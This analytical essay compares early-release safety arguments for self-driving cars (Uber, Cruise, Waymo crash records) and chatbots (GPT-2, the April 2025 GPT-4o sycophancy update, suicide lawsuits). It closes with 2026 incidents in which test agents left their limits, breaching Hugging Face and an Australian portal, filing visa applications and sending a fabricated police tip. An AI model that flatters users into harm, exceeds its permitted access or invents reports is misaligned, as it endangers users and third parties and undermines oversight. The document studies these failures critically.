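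In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objected that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. In practice, a developer has reasons to trust the design before the car reaches a public road, and the miles add to that confidence. Taking this earlier confidence into account is more realistic, but the contributor and his colleagues still found strong claims hard to prove. The confidence a developer can justify after safe driving depends heavily on what it could justify beforehand.

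Kalra and Paddock concluded that it may be impossible to establish these cars' safety before the public uses them, even with better methods. They recommended pilot studies, like the early phases of a drug trial, and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. Their conclusion supports part of the case for early release, because no practical amount of test driving can prove that fatal failures are rare enough. Testing can still find some of the faults that cause those failures. For example, a single test on a closed road can reveal that a car does not brake for a pedestrian.

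### The deaths caused by waiting

Mark Rosekind, then head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, said in 2016 that "we can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect". About 35,000 Americans had died on the roads the year before. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra and her colleague David Groves then tried to estimate how many deaths delaying self-driving cars would cause.

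Kalra and Groves compared three policies, which allowed self-driving cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver. They ran the comparison in 500 scenarios that differed in when companies introduced the cars, how fast people adopted them and how fast they improved. The 10 per cent policy saved more lives than the others in nearly every scenario over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years, according to a passage from their 2017 report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In some scenarios waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths, while in others it made little difference.

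The numbers vary so much because they depend on how safe the cars are, how much of the driving they do and how long the delay lasts. Suppose 35,000 people die on the roads each year. If cars that are 10 per cent safer do a tenth of all driving, they prevent 35,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 350 deaths a year, so a five-year delay leads to 1,750 more deaths. If cars that are 90 per cent safer do half of all driving, they prevent 35,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 15,750 deaths a year. If early release brings that stage forward by ten years, it saves about 157,500 lives.

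Most of the benefit in this example comes from reaching the later stage sooner, and very little from the mediocre cars. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* likewise attributes the lives saved to cars improving faster because they are on the road. This is plausible because a large fleet encounters rare situations more often than a small one. But a company can also learn from simulation and from cars with operators on board. If it learned nearly as fast that way, early release would save far fewer lives.

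The benefit also depends on how the public reacts. In the example, anger over a few terrible crashes would cancel out the 1,750 lives saved in the first five years if it delayed the later stage by about six weeks. People may well be angrier about a death caused by software than about one of the roughly hundred deaths a day in crashes involving human drivers. If they respond by banning the cars or refusing to ride in them, the policy could cost more lives than it saves.

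The lenient policy also depends on knowing that a car is 10 per cent safer than human drivers. By the formula Kalra used in her earlier work with Paddock, confirming such a small improvement in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles. A regulator following this policy could not tell a car that was slightly safer than human drivers from one that was slightly more dangerous. In practice the regulator would have to require injury and crash rates well below those of human drivers, or accept that the first customers are taking part in an experiment.

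### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel, but the software was driving. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber's designers had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

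With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an imminent collision. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, even though a slower impact is less likely to kill. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but traced the conditions behind it to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, an effect called automation complacency. Uber originally put two people in each car but later removed one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody to notice if she looked away. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber also switched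 off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, without fully replacing it. The self-driving division had no staff with a background in safety management. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that Uber "unfortunately did not make safety the top priority".

Herzberg's death is poor evidence that accidents teach developers things they could not otherwise learn. Pedestrians cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and psychologists had described automation complacency decades before the crash. Afterwards, Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on, all of which it could have done before the crash.

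The crash also happened during testing, before Uber had offered any driverless rides. Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plan before it tested on public roads, and the NTSB criticised the state for still having none twenty months later. The board wanted NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments, which were voluntary at the time. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

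### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, which General Motors owned, won permission in 2022 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. It expanded quickly, and in August 2023 California allowed it to carry paying passengers throughout the city at any hour. Days later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the company to halve its fleet there while the agency investigated.

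On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but could not avoid her. It stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

A human driver had started the accident, and few drivers could have avoided the second impact. But a person who had just run somebody over would be very unlikely to drive on, dragging the victim, to find a better place to stop. Crashes like this weaken Bishop's shortcut, because a count of collisions would have included one unavoidable impact but not shown that the software then made the injuries worse.

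When Cruise's staff met state and federal officials the next day, more than a hundred employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's representatives played, or tried to play, a video of the crash over a connection that kept failing, but they did not mention the dragging. The DMV said it had not seen that part of the video. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found no deliberate plan to mislead the officials, but blamed poor leadership and a habit of treating regulators as opponents.

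The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. The following month, it recalled 950 cars and its chief executive resigned. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

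Cruise fixed the software within weeks, but it couldn't restore its regulators' trust as quickly. The fines were trivial for General Motors, but losing the permits did far more damage. This suggests that a regulator's power to stop a service gives a company a stronger reason to be candid than a fine does.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven much further without a person at the wheel than any other American company. It passed one million driverless miles in January 2023 and reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo, its cars were in 841 fewer crashes that injured somebody than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent, and in 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. These figures include every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

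The percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, and about 3 serious ones where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo publishes 95 per cent confidence intervals as error bars on its charts. An approximate calculation from these counts, treating the human rate as exact, gives a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 per cent for serious ones. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain either result. The larger uncertainty is whether Waymo has estimated the human rate correctly.

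Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police reports and official mileage figures for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. It then raises the human injury rate because drivers fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. In the data up to March 2026, the adjusted human rate was 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 for Waymo. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.66, and Waymo's would still be 73 per cent lower.

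The reduction also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the software can prevent crashes by obeying red lights. They had only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, because the software can do little about an inattentive driver behind the car.

Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, have confirmed the general result on a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash reports and kept only the 22 per cent of crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Its injury crash rate was 81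 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. Waymo claims a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco, but that figure counts only injury crashes and compares Waymo with drivers on the busiest streets. The two San Francisco figures therefore do not contradict each other, but they show how much the result depends on which crashes are counted and which drivers are used for comparison.

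Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that Waymo compares cars full of expensive sensors with all human drivers, including distracted drivers and people in old cars. Automatic emergency braking might then explain much of the difference. This objection matters more to someone deciding between a Waymo and a new car with an attentive driver than to a city that wants to know whether its streets have become safer. When Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent human-driven models, Waymo still had about 90 per cent fewer injury claims. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall figures can serve as publicity and draw attention away from unusual failures.

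Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but their proof required those miles to be free of deaths. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved Waymo cars, apparently through other road users' mistakes. With two deaths in 271 million miles, the true death rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the human average that Kalra and Paddock used. The low number of serious injuries makes a rate that high unlikely, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

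### School buses, closed lanes and hand signals

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In 2025 the Austin school district recorded 19 times that Waymo cars failed to stop, once while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software and in December 2025 formally recalled more than 3,000 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began to examine the update in November 2026, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the software further and had received no citations since March. The NTSB is also investigating the school bus violations, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Both agencies are looking into a January 2026 crash in which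 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in late 2025. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States and recalled its cars again, before it had finished a remedy. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo said nobody had been hurt and the cars had hit nothing.

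A second recall that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled, then drove forward into another vehicle after passing traffic blocked its view of him. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* says the company began sending out an update in mid-September. Waymo finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

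After failures like these, Waymo can correct thousands of cars remotely, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. But a repair can fail, as the school bus update may have done, so someone has to keep checking that repairs work. Waymo's statistics also leave out freeways, where some of the incidents happened. More than 200 million miles on city streets provided little evidence about how the cars would handle closed freeway lanes, just as an AI system's good record on one kind of task would not show how it handles another.

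School buses, roadworks and traffic police are foreseeable, and a test track could have included all of them. Waymo may well have tested for them and still missed the particular circumstances in which its cars failed. If so, a longer test might have helped, but it is hard to say how much longer it would have needed to be.

### Crash reports and candour

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It covers contact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury or property damage, so companies must report many crashes that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police. Waymo reported 797 crashes in six months, according to Infobae. In Waymo's data up to March 2026, 41 per cent of the crashes that did not involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

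The order did not exist when Uber's car killed Herzberg. It applied to both Waymo and Cruise, so it cannot explain why Waymo fared better, but it made Cruise's omission an offence and gave IIHS the reports for an independent check on Waymo. AI developers have no public record comparable to crashes per mile, and it would be hard to agree on a unit to replace the mile.

Companies do not have to publish how far their cars drive without a person at the wheel. Waymo does so voluntarily, but IIHS could not calculate a comparable rate for Waymo's competitors. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the current system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. The order also leaves out near misses, such as when a car passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone. The public learned about many of the violations in Austin because the school district had cameras on its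 buses.

Waymo's slower expansion probably helped. It worked on the technology for more than a decade, at first as a Google project, before offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and it added other cities over the following years. Uber removed a safeguard while its software still could not handle a pedestrian in the road, and Cruise was growing fast when regulators lost confidence in it. But Waymo also had a rich parent company that could wait, and it may have had better engineers. Three companies are too few to separate these causes.

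The difference in candour is easier to connect to what happened to the two companies. Cruise lost its permits partly because of what it failed to tell regulators, while Waymo has kept operating through several investigations and recalls. But Waymo has never had to explain a crash as damaging as Cruise's, and it benefits from its voluntary disclosures because they publicise a good record. Officials can more safely rely on what a company tells them when they can check it against crash reports, police records and footage from other people's cameras.

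## Chatbots: releasing early to learn from use

Harm from chatbots is harder to count than car crashes, because it often happens in private and weeks after the conversation. OpenAI nevertheless argues that iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems partly to learn from their use, makes them safer.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It therefore published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes this limited release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

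In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing progressively larger versions while it looked for signs of abuse. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8 per cent of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter. A version about half the full model's size followed in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with research institutions that studied the full model's implications.

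The newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions available by August, but knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language models had also reproduced it. Withholding GPT-2 therefore gave little protection by the end. But some other developers became more careful too. OpenAI recorded that Hugging Face and a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI each held back large models of this kind. The delay probably did the public little harm, since GPT-2 was not yet very useful.

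### From staged release to iterative deployment

Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, OpenAI kept its main models on its own servers and let customers use them over the internet, so it could change or switch off a model that caused problems. This made early release much less risky. In November 2022 the company offered ChatGPT to anyone who signed up.

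In 2023 OpenAI defended early release partly on democratic grounds. It wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, that everyone the technology affects should have a significant say in its development, and that people can discuss it better once they have used it. Altman wrote that year that the harms of release might one day outweigh the benefits, in which case OpenAI would change its plans significantly.

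By March 2025 OpenAI had a more theoretical argument for releasing early. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. The company now expects steady progress, in which people learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

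Miles Brundage, who had worked on GPT-2's release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He argued that GPT-2's release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had proceeded in small steps and shared what it learned at each one. The events of 2019 support him. He also feared that the new account would make caution look alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of danger.

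In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that the worry about GPT-2 led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, but also that the worry was "misplaced". Yet the same document recommends erring on the side of caution under uncertainty and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in, which is roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-2. A worry can be reasonable even if the danger never appears. Altman adds that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and he expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

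### Why small steps might be safer

The basic argument for iterative deployment is that a few hundred testers cannot imagine everything that hundreds of millions of people will try. People's habits also change after release. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI said that many more users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be only slightly worse than the ones developers already know how to handle. A company that kept its models secret for five years and then released the best one would face five years of undiscovered faults at once, in a much more powerful system. Small steps also give everyone else time to prepare. Teachers can change their exams and banks can train staff to recognise AI-written scams while the models are still fairly weak. This argument has no close parallel in medicine,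 where approving a weak drug early does little to prepare patients for a strong one.

Releasing early to learn from use depends on capabilities growing smoothly. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the openness of OpenAI's 2025 account but disputed several of its key assumptions, including that there would be no abrupt changes. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it might limit a dangerous model to trusted users.

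An update that makes a chatbot only slightly more capable can also expose a very large number of people to new risks. Suppose a new version seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A week's trial with 1,000 people has about a 1 per cent chance of including anyone who is harmed. If the company then releases that version to 500 million people, it would harm about 5,000 of them in the first week. Drug companies enlarge their trials gradually to avoid this. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, but it often updates ChatGPT for nearly everyone within a day or two.

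### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of these updates went wrong in April 2025, and OpenAI published two accounts of it. The update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model since May 2024, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

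To update a chatbot, OpenAI has the model write many responses and scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. It then trains the model to give more responses like the high-scoring ones. This time the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

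An invented example shows how this can happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

Training favours the honest answer when *w* is below one third and flattery when it is above, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns.

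The finished update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before launch measured it.

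The update had good scores, but a few experts felt uneasy about it. The company launched it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". Managers understandably trusted the scores, which mostly measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. Users' approval had helped make the model too flattering, and was then the main evidence for releasing the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend OpenAI monitored how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million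 people were using ChatGPT each week.

Five days is much faster than in the Boeing 737 MAX or Vioxx cases. The public accounts were also useful. The developer Simon Willison had found the first "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good post-mortem (Willison, 2025), the report engineers write after a system breaks down.

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions. It added tests for sycophancy and gave hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try new versions first. These changes are sensible but voluntary, and no outside body comparable to the NTSB checks whether OpenAI keeps to them.

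The episode only weakly supports the idea that developers must release a chatbot to discover its faults. OpenAI could have found this fault before launch, since researchers at Anthropic had published tests for sycophancy in 2023 and OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. OpenAI mainly learned from the release that its launch process relied on the wrong evidence, and perhaps a company learns that properly only by making an embarrassing mistake.

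### Lawsuits over suicides

Flattery is easy to spot because users can post a ridiculous answer online within minutes, but other harms develop over months of private conversation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Restoring the previous version could not correct whatever may have gone wrong in his conversations.

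His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". They also allege that the company cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to a week to launch before Google. OpenAI denies the allegations. It argued that any harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

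This defence is hard to reconcile with iterative deployment. OpenAI releases its models partly because it cannot foresee how people will use them, so it should expect some unforeseen uses and plan for them. A court may still accept the defence, because it must decide what the company owed this particular user and what caused his death.

In August 2025, when GPT-4o had been in use for fifteen months, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Testers might have learned this useful lesson before anyone was at risk if they had simulated weeks of conversation with a troubled teenager. The company introduced parental controls in September.

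More families sued in November 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion covering the first eight cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. After a hearing in January 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve cases so that one court could handle their shared questions. He paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains.

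The number of cases has kept growing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. For now, these suits show what the families allege and which harms deserve investigation, but they do not establish that ChatGPT caused a death.

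One of the later suits concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned how she should stop taking her seizure medication and urged her to hide this from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February, the day after she died and more than nine months after the sycophancy episode.

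OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when a newer model replaced it. Many users protested, including some who had become attached to it, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. A developer can technically replace a chatbot overnight, but users' attachment makes this much harder. The most attached users may include some of the people the chatbot is harming.

### What the figures on distress can show

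In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this was

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people.

The company estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It said that conversations with these signs are rare and hard to measure.

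These numbers count people whose messages showed distress. They do not show that ChatGPT caused it, because many people were already in distress when they opened the app. American surveys find that about 1.4 per cent of adults make a suicide plan in a given year. If each of them were in this state for about five and a half weeks, then in any one week the share would be

1.4% × 5.5 / 52 ≈ 0.15%,

which is the same as OpenAI's figure. ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and many people never tell a chatbot about such plans, so the match is partly luck. But it shows that 1.2 million is roughly the number one might expect even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The figure is equally compatible with ChatGPT making some people worse and helping others.

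OpenAI said that its newest model responded as intended in 91 per cent of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. The company chose these conversations for being difficult, so the 9 per cent failure rate can't be applied to the 1.2 million. The quality of the answers still matters a great deal, because even a failure rate of 1 per cent would affect 12,000 people a week.

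To find out whether a new version makes distress more common, OpenAI could give it to a random group of users and compare them with users of the old version. Suppose the new version raised the weekly share of users showing suicidal intent by a tenth, from 0.15 to 0.165 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, each group would need about

7.84 × (0.0015 + 0.00165) / 0.00015² ≈ 1.1 million people.

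No drug company could afford a trial of this size, but both groups together would make up less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's users. One weakness of the comparison is that people may confide more in a chatbot they trust more. OpenAI would also learn little about deaths, which are far rarer. The trial would still provide much better evidence than complaints and lawsuits, but OpenAI would have to deliberately give a possibly harmful version to a million people, some of them suicidal.

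### The public as test subjects

Critics of iterative deployment object that it experiments on the public without their consent. Drug researchers need informed consent from each volunteer and approval from an ethics committee, while software companies can usually run an A/B test without either. The GPT-4o update illustrates the objection well, since OpenAI did not announce it in advance, and few users can have known that their approval of the answers was helping to train the model.

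Consent requires knowing the risk, so it isn't enough for a defender to answer that users accept the terms of service and are free to stop. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the eight states allege OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people at serious risk. If this is true, users agreed to use a product that was less safe than they had been told.

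Users' consent would not cover other people who might be harmed. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother in Connecticut and then himself, and lawyers allege that ChatGPT had worsened his mental illness. His mother had not agreed to any risk he may have accepted by using it, and her estate sued in state court. In April 2026 a federal judge let his own estate pursue a separate suit, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

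OpenAI replies that people can have a say in how AI develops only if they have experience of it, and that otherwise a few companies will decide everything in private. Altman made much the same point when he rejected the idea of a single laboratory keeping the technology to itself. This is a strong argument against permanent secrecy, and ordinary users did notice the sycophancy quickly. But using a product doesn't give people a say in it. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that societies would have to find democratic ways of deciding which disruptions to accept, yet it still decides alone when to release each model.

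OpenAI's plan to offer some versions to volunteers first is an improvement and answers part of the objection. Asking for volunteers works less well for children, who cannot give the same consent as adults. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, want the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). This would require proof of safety before release to children, while adults could keep using the chatbot as before.

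A developer can also learn from use before releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a new model to a limited number of its own staff, monitored it closely and paused access when problems appeared. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That is a good reason to watch a model in use, but doing so doesn't require hundreds of millions of users. Staff who know that a model is experimental can watch for strange behaviour and report it. Their use is much less likely to reveal how months of late-night conversation would affect a lonely teenager, so a chatbot developer would still need longer trials with informed volunteers and people trained to look after them.

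## AI agents in 2026: accidents during testing and who learned from them

Testing a model inside the company protects the public only if the model stays within the company's systems. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers had set, mostly during training and evaluations. Some reached the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests. These incidents are good evidence on whether the AI industry learns from accidents as aviation does, because investigators could date most of them and read what the agents wrote while working.

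### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The breach of Hugging Face was the most serious of these accidents. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI worked out the connection on 20 July and told the public a day later (OpenAI, 2026).

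OpenAI's agents also breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that handles claims under the country's public health insurance. TechRadar's 3 December opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during similar tests. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, Anthropic had told the models they could not reach the internet, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left them connected. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests dated back to April. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, which suggests Anthropic discovered the breaches that day.

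Anthropic reported further cases on 9 October. A research model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form filled in the real one. In all, Anthropic's agents sent the State Department 20 visa applications, which the department did not process because they were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective read it.

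| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Told those affected | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | — | — | 84 days after the breach | — |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Probably 23 July | — | 30 July |
| Anthropic: visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
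| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The two companies were about equally slow to give notice, taking 84 days in the Australian case and 81 days for the police tip. TechRadar's article gives 72 days for the tip, but that counts only the time until Anthropic found it, not the time until it told the police. The delay for the visa applications is less certain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, while other reports imply August 2026. The State Department heard about them after roughly five to ten weeks if 2026 is right, or after more than a year if 2025 is right.

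Philadelphia's police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Of those days, 72 passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Hugging Face waited nine days for OpenAI's notice, eight of them before OpenAI saw the alert that led it to the breach. In both cases, most of the delay came from failing to notice the incident. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the smaller part of each delay.

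An agent's intrusion is easier to miss than a plane crash, because it can leave no trace in the places its developer is watching. The alert on 19 July was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, in activity separate from the Hugging Face breach. Without it, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection. Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing old transcripts, the records of what its models did and wrote. It began this review in July with hacking tests and later extended it to every kind of test in which Claude could have reached the internet. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted the review, though Anthropic may have had other reasons. If the announcement did prompt it, the review is a good example of one AI company learning from another's accident.

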